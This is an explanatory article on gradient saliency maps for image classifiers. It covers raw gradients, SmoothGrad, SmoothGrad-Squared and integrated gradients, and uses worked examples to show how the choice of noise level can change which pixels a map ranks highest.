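# Reliability and faithfulness of gradient saliency maps

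## What a gradient saliency map is and how it is smoothed

A gradient saliency map assigns each pixel of an image a number that measures how strongly an image classifier's output responds to a small change in that pixel. The map is usually shown as a heatmap. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of an image a neural network relies on, for example whether a network that labels a photograph "gazelle" responds to the animal or to the grass behind it. The maps are quick to compute but often hard to read, because the bright pixels are scattered across the picture. Users commonly smooth them by averaging the maps computed from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The user chooses how much noise to add, and the finished map can change a great deal with that choice, yet there is rarely a known correct map to compare it with.

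### From a class score to a map

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers (for a colour photograph, the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel) and computes a class score for each class it can recognise. It outputs the class with the highest score. The gradient of a class score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each number in the image. If the derivative for a pixel's red brightness is 3, then raising that brightness by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03.

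The usual recipe for turning this list into a picture comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who credit an earlier paper on Bayesian classification with a similar technique. They began with a linear classifier,

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c,$$

where $I$ is the image written out as one long list, $w_c$ is a list of weights for the class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Here the size of a weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that linear function are the entries of the gradient at $I_0$. So Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient, dropped the signs and, for a colour image, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel:

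$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|,$$

with $k$ running over red, green and blue. All this takes a single backward pass through the network, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, except that the weights stay fixed and the derivatives run all the way back to the pixels. A map made this way, from the gradient at the image itself with no noise added, is a raw gradient map.

A pixel is bright in such a map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they used this idea in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. Their network was trained only on image labels, without boxes. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour-segmentation program to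 find the rest of the object. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on boxes. The maps evidently carry some information about where the object is, although the segmentation program also helped locate it. The result does not show what the network uses, since it may use the background too.

### A three-pixel example

Take a grey-scale "image" of three pixels, with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a linear class score

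$$S(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 2.$$

For the image $x = (0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0)$, the score is $0.6 - 1.8 + 0 + 2 = 0.8$. Its derivatives are the three weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gradient, with sign | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × brightness | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0 |

The gradient is easy to check by hand. Brightening only pixel 1 by 0.1 raises the score from 0.8 to 1.1, and brightening only pixel 2 by 0.1 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6. Each of the last three rows of the table is used as a saliency map. All three describe the same model at the same image, but they would produce different pictures.

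### From numbers to a picture

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard smoothing method in *SmoothGrad*, a paper from Google. They prefer the term "sensitivity map", and "pixel attribution map" is also used. They found that how a map's numbers are turned into colours can greatly affect the impression it makes, and they discuss three choices.

One choice in displaying the map is whether to keep the gradient's sign. On a signed scale from black to white, pixel 2 in the example would be the darkest of the three, but in absolute values it is nearly as bright as pixel 1, which hides the fact that brightening it counts against the class. The better choice depends on the images. In MNIST, whose handwritten digits are always white, a positive gradient reliably marks evidence for the class. For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps from absolute values.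 They suggest this may be because the sign mostly reflects the lighting, since a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one.

Another choice is how to display extreme values, since a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If most values in a map lie near 1 and one pixel reaches 200, a linear grey scale up to 200 gives the ordinary pixels about half a percent of full brightness, and the map looks black. The SmoothGrad paper therefore caps values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the top brightness, which hides the differences among them, however large.

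The last choice is whether to multiply the gradient by the image. This tends to give simpler and sharper maps, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the input can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. If black is coded as 0, black pixels are always 0 in the product, so the map would not show a black ball on a white background even if the classifier correctly found it. In the example, pixel 3 drops to 0 for this reason, and pixel 2 now ranks above pixel 1.

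There is still a decent argument for multiplying the gradient by the pixel's brightness. In a linear model, the product of weight and brightness is the pixel's contribution to the score. The three products sum to −1.2, which is the score of this image, 0.8, minus the score of an all-black one, 2. Both rows are valid. The product row measures what each pixel contributes compared with black, while the gradient row measures how the score would respond if the pixel changed slightly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, concludes that no such method is free of assumptions and that authors should report the assumptions along with the heatmap. Authors should also report every setting they chose, including the noise level, number of samples, baseline and colour scaling.

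### Why raw maps look speckled

Even with careful colouring, a raw gradient map of a photograph typically shows some bright pixels roughly concentrated near the object and others scattered in a way that looks random to a human eye. Smilkov and colleagues proposed two explanations.

The speckle may be accurate in showing that certain pixels scattered over the image are central to how the network reaches its output, even though that seems odd to a person.

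Alternatively, the speckle may come from small-scale fluctuations in the derivative that are irrelevant to the classification. Modern image networks mostly use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The slope of such a unit jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient of a network with many of them jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Nothing in ordinary training prevents this. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the effect by moving one image in a random direction, by so little that the first and last images look identical. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

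A small ripple in a score can cause large swings in its gradient. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ changes the score by at most 0.01, but it changes the derivative by up to 10 in either direction. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) generalises the point, proving that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features and that adding noise damps them.

The single-pixel demonstration shows that the fluctuation exists, at least for that image. It doesn't show that the fluctuation is meaningless, since it is part of the function the network computes. A raw gradient describes exactly how the output responds to changes much smaller than anyone cares about. For changes a person could see, an average over a neighbourhood seems to be a better summary. But some of the fine structure may matter to the output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness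 Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, state that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. If so, part of the speckle is genuine, and removing it would lose information about the network. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, hypothesised instead that noise appears when irrelevant features get through the ReLU units, and proposed blocking them with a threshold at each layer. In late 2025, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still described it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or only the limits of the method.

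### SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared

SmoothGrad follows from the second explanation. If the gradient at one point is unreliable because it fluctuates, take the average gradient over the surroundings of that point. An exact average over all nearby images is out of reach, because the space of images has as many dimensions as the image has numbers, so Smilkov and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

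$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$ is the gradient of the class score at the image $x$. In practice the user draws a random number for every pixel value from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, adds these numbers to the image, and computes the gradient of the same class score at the noisy copy. After $n$ rounds with fresh noise each time, the user averages the $n$ gradients and colours the result. The network itself stays as it was. The cost is $n$ backward passes where a raw map needs one.

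The noise level is $\sigma$ as a share of the range of pixel values. With pixels from 0 to 255, a noise level of 10% means a standard deviation of 25.5. The customary noise level is 10% to 20%. Smilkov and colleagues chose this range by looking at the maps, and they saw little further change beyond about 50 samples.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) writes SmoothGrad both as an average over a finite sample and as an expectation, the value that the average approaches as the sample grows. Raising $n$, the number of samples, brings the computed map closer to the expectation. Changing $\sigma$, the noise level, changes the expectation, so more samples can't make up for a badly chosen $\sigma$. The noise level matters in real networks because they are nonlinear, so their gradients vary with the input.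 The model in the three-pixel example is linear and has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns (3, −2, 0.5) whatever the values of $n$ and $\sigma$.

Averaging signed gradients can also hide pixels that strongly affect the score. If a pixel's derivative is +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, its SmoothGrad value is 0, even though the score responds strongly to it in every copy. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, still gives 0.

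SmoothGrad-Squared avoids the cancellation by squaring each gradient before averaging:

$$\hat{M}^{\,2}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i)^2 .$$

The same pixel now gets 9. In the linear example the map becomes (9, 4, 0.25), in the same order as the absolute values but with more contrast. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as an unpublished variant that was nonetheless the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. Anyone who ran that code as it came therefore got a different map from the one defined in the paper. (Hooker and colleagues leave out the division by $n$, which *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) includes; the ranking of pixels is the same either way.)

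VarGrad, a related method, takes the variance of the noisy gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared, the mean of the squared gradients, equals VarGrad plus the square of the mean gradient, so the two match wherever the mean gradient is zero. Hooker and colleagues report that for many images the mean is small enough to make the two maps look alike. If so, the noisy gradients often cancel when averaged, and the signed average measures a consistent direction of response while the squared average measures the strength of response in any direction.

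### Integrated gradients

Fluctuation is one weakness of the raw gradient; saturation is another, and integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addresses it. Their example is a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input has plainly raised the output compared with $x = 0$. (SmoothGrad with a little noise around 2 would return zero too.) The user of integrated gradients picks a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black one, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

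$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the values over all pixels sum to the difference between the output at the image and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Using 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximates the integral to within 5%. The user also has to choose the baseline. Because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, a black pixel measured against a black baseline always gets zero.

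### Robustness, readability, plausibility and faithfulness

People often praise saliency maps for several different qualities at once. Robustness is how little a map changes in response to something that should not matter, such as an invisible alteration of the image. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies what was changed. Readability is how easily a person sees a clear, recognisable shape in the map. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a person thinks the evidence should be. Faithfulness is how accurately the map shows what the model's output depends on.

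A Sobel filter, a small fixed formula that marks the edges in a photograph, produces a map that has some of these properties but not others. Hooker and colleagues use it as a control. The outline of a bird in a Sobel map is easy to read, and many viewers would accept it as a plausible account of how a network recognises birds. The map is also robust to any change in the network, but only because the filter doesn't use the network, so the map can't be a faithful explanation of the network's output.

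The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language models but whose argument also applies to saliency maps. They argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Hooker and colleagues make the same point about the lack of ground truth, since researchers who knew what was important to the model would have no reason to estimate it.

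Researchers therefore test saliency maps indirectly. In a randomization test, they replace the model's weights or its training labels with random ones and see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the model has learned. In deletion and insertion tests, they remove or add pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the class score changes. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely on deletion and insertion tests in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* because they argue that a plausible heatmap is not enough.

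### Where the maps are in use

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the raw gradient map first, notes that it tends to be noisy, and then covers Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to make a coarser heatmap. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal and Alam (2026) say that gradient methods are widely used for image classifiers but that the maps are often noisy and unstable. Unlike SmoothGrad, which changes how the user computes the map, their method changes how the network trains. In a study with 65 participants, people perceived the resulting maps as more trustworthy, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is evidence about plausibility.

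*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) shows raw saliency maps of a standard ImageNet classifier beside the photographs, taking the maximum over colour channels, much as was done in 2013. Gu and colleagues include the raw gradient as a baseline for classifiers. They consider gradients unreliable for language models that also take images, because the answer depends on how the image and text interact, so they mask parts of the image and measure the effect instead.

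SmoothGrad is also used on data other than photographs. *Applicability Evaluation of Selected xAI Methods for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) covers networks that extract the parameters of a signal, and reports SmoothGrad values in the signal regions that were low for two models and high for a third. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to agents that learn by trial and error, with 20 samples and $\sigma = 0.1$, which is a 10% noise level only if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 samples and noise levels from 5% to 20%.

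## Why the map changes with the noise level

The noise level σ determines what a SmoothGrad map converges to. The expected map is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the class score, and each noise level blurs the score by a different amount. Maps of the same photograph at two noise levels are therefore gradients of different functions, and they can rank the same pixels in opposite orders even when both are computed correctly.

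### The averaged map is the gradient of a blurred score

To blur a class score, replace its value at each image by its average over noisy copies of that image. If $q_\sigma$ is the probability density of the noise, the blurred score is

$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[S(x+\epsilon)] = \int S(x+\epsilon)\, q_\sigma(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon .$$

The distribution of the noise does not depend on $x$, so the derivative can move inside the integral:

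$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla S(x+\epsilon)\, q_\sigma(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \mathbb{E}[\nabla S(x+\epsilon)] .$$

The left side is the raw gradient map of the blurred score, and the right side is the expected SmoothGrad map of the original score. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state this result as a proposition in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*: applying SmoothGrad to a model is the same as computing the raw gradient of a different model, the original one convolved with Gaussian noise. Convolution is the general name for this kind of blurring, which with only two input dimensions would be the Gaussian blur of photo-editing software. Here it blurs the score as a function of the image, not the photograph itself.

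The identity holds under weak conditions on the score. A ReLU network has kinks where no gradient exists, but they take up no volume in the space of images, so a random noisy copy lands on one with probability zero. Blurring rounds the kinks off. For example, if a pixel's brightness lies 0.1 above the point where a single ReLU unit switches on, the raw slope is 1. With noise, the average slope is the share of noisy copies that stay above the switching point, which is 98% at σ = 0.05, 84% at σ = 0.1 and 69% at σ = 0.2. A pixel 0.1 below the switching point has a raw slope of 0 and average slopes of 2%, 16% and 31% at the same noise levels. The average slope therefore rises gradually around the switching point instead of jumping from 0 to 1, and more noise spreads the rise over a wider range of brightness. Wang and colleagues recount a similar earlier result for networks with one hidden layer.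 If Softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, replaces every ReLU unit, the raw gradient of the new network is a good approximation to SmoothGrad on the old one.

Agarwal and colleagues derive another expression for the expected map, which contains no gradient at all. The entry for pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(S(x+\epsilon),\, \epsilon_i\big)}{\sigma^2},$$

the covariance between the class score and the noise in that pixel, divided by the variance of the noise. They show that these numbers are also the slopes of the linear function that best fits the score across the noisy copies, in the least-squares sense. The user who picks σ is picking how wide a region the linear fit has to cover. Fit a straight line to a short piece of a winding road and then to a long piece, and the two lines will usually point in different directions, though both fits are correct. In the taxonomy of Sarpong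 and Commey, the distribution of the perturbations is one of five choices that define an attribution method, and it settles which neighbourhood counts as local.

The identity holds only for the signed average. Taking absolute values after averaging, for display, is fine because the map then shows the size of each entry in the gradient of $S_\sigma$. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging gives a different quantity, which need not be the gradient of any blurred score.

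Blurring also explains why SmoothGrad maps are more robust to small changes of the image than raw ones. Wang and colleagues prove that if the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, the expected map cannot change faster than $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance that the image moves. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ cuts this bound to a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues assume a bounded gradient instead of a bounded score, and their bound is proportional to $1/\sigma$. Both theorems concern the blurred function. Blurring a class probability, which lies between 0 and 1, with ever more noise shrinks its gradient towards zero at every image, which makes the map more robust but eventually leaves it with no information about the network.

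### Two pixels that change places

An example small enough to solve by hand shows how the ranking of pixels can reverse. Take an "image" of two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, both at 0.5, and the class score

$$S(x) = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.1\sin\big(20(x_2 - 0.5)\big).$$

The score rises steadily by a total of 0.5 as pixel 1 goes from black to white. Pixel 2 adds a sine wave that completes about three full cycles over the same range and never moves the score by more than 0.1 in either direction.

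The derivative for pixel 1 is 0.5 everywhere. The derivative for pixel 2 is $2\cos(20(x_2-0.5))$, which equals 2 at this image. The raw gradient is (0.5, 2.0), so a raw map would show pixel 2 four times as bright as pixel 1.

Now blur the score. The first term is linear and the noise averages to zero, so that term stays as it was. For the second, the addition formula for sines gives

$$\sin\big(20(x_2+\epsilon-0.5)\big) = \sin\big(20(x_2-0.5)\big)\cos(20\epsilon) + \cos\big(20(x_2-0.5)\big)\sin(20\epsilon).$$

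Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so $\sin(20\epsilon)$ averages to zero. The average of $\cos(k\epsilon)$ under Gaussian noise is a standard result, $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which for $k = 20$ is $e^{-200\sigma^2}$. The blurred score is therefore

$$S_\sigma(x) = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.1\,e^{-200\sigma^2}\sin\big(20(x_2 - 0.5)\big),$$

the same function with a flatter ripple, and its gradient at the image is $(0.5,\ 2e^{-200\sigma^2})$.

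| Noise level σ | Height of the ripple in the blurred score | Map entry, pixel 1 | Map entry, pixel 2 | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 0.100 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |

The two entries are equal where $e^{-200\sigma^2} = 0.25$, at σ ≈ 0.083. Someone who uses 5% noise will report that pixel 2 matters more, and someone who uses 10% will report that pixel 1 does. At 15%, pixel 2 is almost invisible in the map. These are expected values, so more samples would only make each user more confident in their own answer.

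Which pixel matters more to the original score depends on the size of the change. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the score by 0.005, and brightening pixel 2 by 0.01 raises it by 0.020. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.2 raises the score by 0.1, but brightening pixel 2 by 0.2 lowers it by 0.076, because the larger step goes past the crest of pixel 2's wave.

A map at σ = 0.1 is better understood as a slope fitted across all the noisy copies than as the effect of changing each pixel by 0.1. In the example, a single step of 0.1 raises the score more through pixel 2 (0.091) than through pixel 1 (0.05), yet the map ranks pixel 1 higher. This is because some of the noisy copies lie 0.2 away, where the effect of pixel 2 has reversed, and they lower its average.

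*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) expresses the same effect as a series, in which SmoothGrad is approximately the raw gradient plus corrections built from its higher derivatives and weighted by even powers of σ. The leading correction is $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the gradient's second derivatives over all pixels. For pixel 2 the series begins $2 - 400\sigma^2 + 40{,}000\sigma^4$, which at σ = 0.05 gives 1.25, close to the exact 1.21. At σ = 0.15 the same three terms give 13.25 where the exact value is 0.02, so a short series is useful only for light noise. The theorem also assumes that the score has several continuous derivatives, which is not true of a ReLU network. Between a ReLU network's kinks the gradient is constant, so every correction is zero and the series wrongly gives the raw gradient at every noise level. The blurred-score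 identity holds for both smooth and ReLU networks.

### A filter on how fast the score varies

The sine in the example is less special than it looks. Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast, and SmoothGrad acts on each wave separately. The angular frequency $k$ of a wave is the number of radians it runs through while the pixel goes from black to white. The ripple of pixel 2 has $k = 20$. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by $k$, and averaging over the noise multiplies it by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. A wave of frequency $k$ therefore enters the SmoothGrad map with weight

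$$k\, e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* centres on this idea and describes it in terms of signal processing. The gradient is a high-pass filter, which favours fast variation, and the noise is a low-pass filter, which removes it. Together they make a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. The derivative of the weight with respect to $k$ is $(1 - k^2\sigma^2)\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the weight peaks at $k = 1/\sigma$. At 5% noise the peak is at $k = 20$, a wave that repeats after 31% of the brightness range. At 10% it is at $k = 10$, which repeats after 63% of the range. At 20% the favoured wave is longer than the whole range from black to white. The usual 10% to 20% noise therefore produces a map of fairly broad trends in each pixel. A raw map has $\sigma = 0$, so the weight keeps increasing with frequency, which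 accounts for at least part of the speckle.

The peak is the frequency with the largest weight at one noise level. Each wave's own weight only falls as the noise grows. Even pixel 2, which has exactly the favoured frequency for 5% noise, has a lower entry in the 5% map than in the raw map. Slow waves gain rank because fast ones fade sooner, and the usual rescaling to full brightness will also make them look as though they had grown.

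Waves can also cancel one another at the image, and then the fading of a fast one uncovers a slow one. Suppose the score contained a further term, $-0.2\sin(5(x_2-0.5))$. It contributes −1 to the raw derivative of pixel 2, which drops from 2 to 1 and stays positive. At 10% noise the fast wave is down to 0.27 while the slow one is still at −0.88, so the entry is −0.61. On a signed colour scale, pixel 2 would now appear as evidence against the class. (Pixels do change sign with the noise level in the SmoothGrad maps of a real ImageNet classifier that the paper displays.)

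Frequency here describes how often the score rises and falls as one pixel goes from black to white while its neighbours stay the same. In image processing, the word usually describes variation across the picture, where high frequency means fine detail, such as grass or fur, and low frequency means large smooth areas. A pixel's frequency in the sense used here can be high in a clear sky or low in a patch of grass. The paper does report that fine detail is more likely to be high-frequency for the model as well, but this is an observation about particular networks and does not follow from the mathematics. So σ does not necessarily work like the radius of a blur brush, removing small objects and sparing large ones. The paper also warns against comparing frequencies between images.

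Its analysis takes one pixel at a time, which understates how much the noise removes from scores that combine many pixels. Because the noise is independent in each pixel, a wave that depends on several pixels fades according to the sum of their squared frequencies. For example, if a sine wave combines 100 pixels, each with a frequency of only 2, the sum of squares is $100 \times 4 = 400$. This is the same as for one pixel with $k = 20$, so at 10% noise the wave loses 86% of its height, as the ripple did. How much a given σ removes therefore depends on how the network combines its inputs, which is one reason a noise level that suits one model may not suit another.

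Some waves never appear in the map. If the sine of pixel 2 is replaced by a cosine, the image sits exactly on a crest, where the slope is zero. The slopes on either side of the crest cancel in the average, so the SmoothGrad entry is zero at every noise level. *On Spectral Properties* treats this as a reason to square the gradients before averaging them.

### Squared gradients and contradictory rankings

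For SmoothGrad-Squared the paper derives a similar filter. In terms of angular frequency, a wave has the weight

$$k^2 e^{-2k^2\sigma^2},$$

multiplied by the wave's power, the square of its height. This is a band again, with its peak at about $0.71/\sigma$.

The paper's Proposition 1 uses the formula to prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can reverse its ranking of two pixels when the noise level changes. The proof assumes that all pixels contribute equally in total, but each at a single frequency of its own. If one pixel has frequency 5 and another has frequency 20, their weights without noise are 25 and 400. At 5% noise the weights are 22 and 54, and at 10% they are 15 and 0.13. The order flips at σ ≈ 0.06. Any two different frequencies have such a crossing point, with the higher-frequency pixel ranked first below it and second above it. Since the two pixels are assumed to contribute equally,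 neither ranking reflects their total contribution.

The derivation assumes a linear response, meaning that the network's response to a whole cloud of noisy copies is the weighted sum of its responses to the single copies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* calls this a strong assumption for a deep network and ties its validity to noise that stays close to the image. The assumption always holds for the average score, because an average is a weighted sum by definition. It does not automatically hold for the average of squares, and the two-pixel example gives a simple test of that case.

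At a noisy copy the gradient of pixel 2 is $2\cos(20\epsilon)$. Its square is $4\cos^2(20\epsilon) = 2 + 2\cos(40\epsilon)$, and the average over the noise is

$$2\left(1 + e^{-800\sigma^2}\right).$$

Pixel 2's value is 4 with no noise, falls to 2.27 at σ = 0.05 and to 2.00 at σ = 0.10, and stays there. Pixel 1's value is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ at every noise level, so pixel 2 is always at least eight times as bright.

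For $k = 20$, the paper's formula has a damping factor of $e^{-800\sigma^2}$, which exactly matches the decaying part of the answer, but it omits the constant 2. That constant remains at every noise level because squares are never negative, so the squared slopes of a ripple cannot cancel. The derivation loses it by replacing the average of the squared gradient with the total power of a smoothed gradient, which amounts to smoothing before squaring. The filter formula is therefore only an approximation for the squared case, although the band-pass weight for the plain average is exact. The paper's two remedies, a rule for choosing σ and an average over many noise levels, are based on the squared formula, so they are also approximate.

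The conclusion of Proposition 1 can still hold for a squared average, but for a different reason. SmoothGrad-Squared blurs the squared gradient, so a pixel loses rank as the noise increases if its slope is steep close to the image and flat further out. For example, two ReLU units can replace pixel 2's ripple with a short ramp, whose slope is 2 within 0.01 of the pixel's current brightness and 0 beyond. Pixel 2's squared average is then 4 times the share of noisy copies that land on the ramp, which gives 0.63 at 5% noise, 0.32 at 10% and 0.21 at 15%. Pixel 1's stays at 0.25, so the ranking reverses near 13% noise.

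The plain and squared maps can also disagree at the same noise level. With the original ripple, 10% noise and the same noisy copies, SmoothGrad ranks pixel 1 first by almost two to one, while SmoothGrad-Squared ranks pixel 2 first by eight to one. They disagree because the score responds strongly to pixel 2, but in no consistent direction. A map is hard to interpret if its caption gives σ but omits whether the gradients were squared.

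### Noisy copies unlike the training images

The mathematics so far holds for any score, including one that behaves strangely on noisy images. SmoothGrad evaluates the network only on noisy images, and most networks are trained on few of them. The blurred score therefore depends partly on how the network responds to images unlike most of its training data.

The noisy copies are farther from the original image than the phrase "averaging over nearby images" suggests. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Adding 10% noise to each one moves the image a total distance of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$, measured in units of the brightness range. With so many dimensions, practically every copy ends up at almost exactly that distance, and none stays close to the original. Brightening the whole photograph by a tenth of the range would move it equally far,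 but real photographs do differ in overall brightness, while few contain independent speckle in every pixel.

Noise also pushes some pixels out of the permitted range. For example, a black pixel at 0 becomes negative in half of the noisy copies. If the software clips these values back to 0, the identity no longer holds exactly, because the noise distribution then depends on the pixel's original value.

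*On Spectral Properties* gives evidence that a network can behave oddly under heavy noise. The paper adds increasing noise to the inputs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and tracks its predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy rises at first, but it then falls on ImageNet and levels off too early on Food101, a set of food photographs, whereas one would expect it to climb to its maximum as noise obscures the image. The paper suggests that this happens because the noise exceeds the range of values in the training data and because larger input values produce larger class scores, and so overconfident predictions. A SmoothGrad map made at noise levels where entropy falls describes a network that has grown more certain while its input has become less recognisable. The paper sets its maximum noise at the level where the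 anomaly begins and expresses σ as a fraction of that maximum, so σ = 0.5 there does not mean noise of 50% of the pixel range.

Enough noise changes the predicted class itself. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) studied a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 misclassifies as a killer whale. Unlike the maps discussed so far, theirs start from the network's most salient filters, the small sets of weights to which its error is unusually sensitive, and mark the pixels that make those filters salient. They also tried a SmoothGrad version, adding noise to the image and taking gradients with respect to the weights. Up to 10% noise, the maps were very similar to the unsmoothed one and the network still predicted "killer whale". With more noise, the map faded in the sky and concentrated on a seal also in the picture. At 50%, the network's predictions included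 "mongoose" and "plane", and the map no longer agreed with the original.

This example covers one image and a different kind of saliency, but the same problem applies to ordinary SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad differentiates the score of the class the user chose, even at noisy copies that the network assigns to another class. If the network classifies noisy copies of a killer whale image as mongooses and planes, the average of their gradients is a doubtful explanation of the killer whale classification.

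The intermediate noise levels are perhaps more instructive here, because the map looks better at those levels. Levin and colleagues suggest that noise destroys the sparse, accidental cues that the network had relied on, while the seal remains as a reason for the mistake. If so, the smoothed map accurately describes what drives the answer on noisy images. On the clean image, however, the accidental cues did matter. The network still answered "killer whale" when Levin and colleagues masked only the seal, but it recognised the shark when they masked the most salient areas of the unsmoothed map. The tidier map could therefore mislead a user who wanted to know why the network had misread the original photograph.

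### Random error from too few samples

Everything above concerns the expected map. In practice, SmoothGrad approximates it by averaging a finite number $n$ of noisy gradients, and the random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo (random sampling) estimate of the convolution that σ defines.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient of pixel 1 is the same at every noisy copy, so its entry in the map has no random error. The gradient of pixel 2 varies from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of about 1.39 at 10% noise. With 50 samples, the entry for pixel 2 has a standard error of $1.39/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.20$ around its expected value of 0.27. In roughly one such map in eight, it will exceed pixel 1's entry of 0.5, reversing the expected ranking. With 200 samples, this happens in about one map in a hundred.

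Heavier noise increases the random error relative to the remaining signal. At σ = 0.15 the expected entry for pixel 2 is 0.02, but individual gradients still range from −2 to 2, so the standard error with 50 samples is again 0.20, about nine times the expected entry. Reducing the error to the size of the entry would take about 4,000 samples. A strongly smoothed map made from few samples therefore shows mostly random error where a pixel's effect on the score varies quickly.

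Agarwal and colleagues give a general bound. For an error of at most $e$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{G}{e}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

where $G$ is the largest size the gradient can reach, $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Halving the error takes four times the samples. The number of inputs enters only through its logarithm, which is good news for large photographs. The noise level does not appear, since the bound has to cover the worst case. In their experiments σ did make a difference: on a small network that predicts bankruptcies from 15 financial figures, SmoothGrad and the linear fit agreed after fewer samples when the noise was weaker. About 100 samples were enough for close agreement on all three of their datasets, far fewer than the theory asks for. None of these datasets consisted of images, however,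 so the figure is no guide for photographs.

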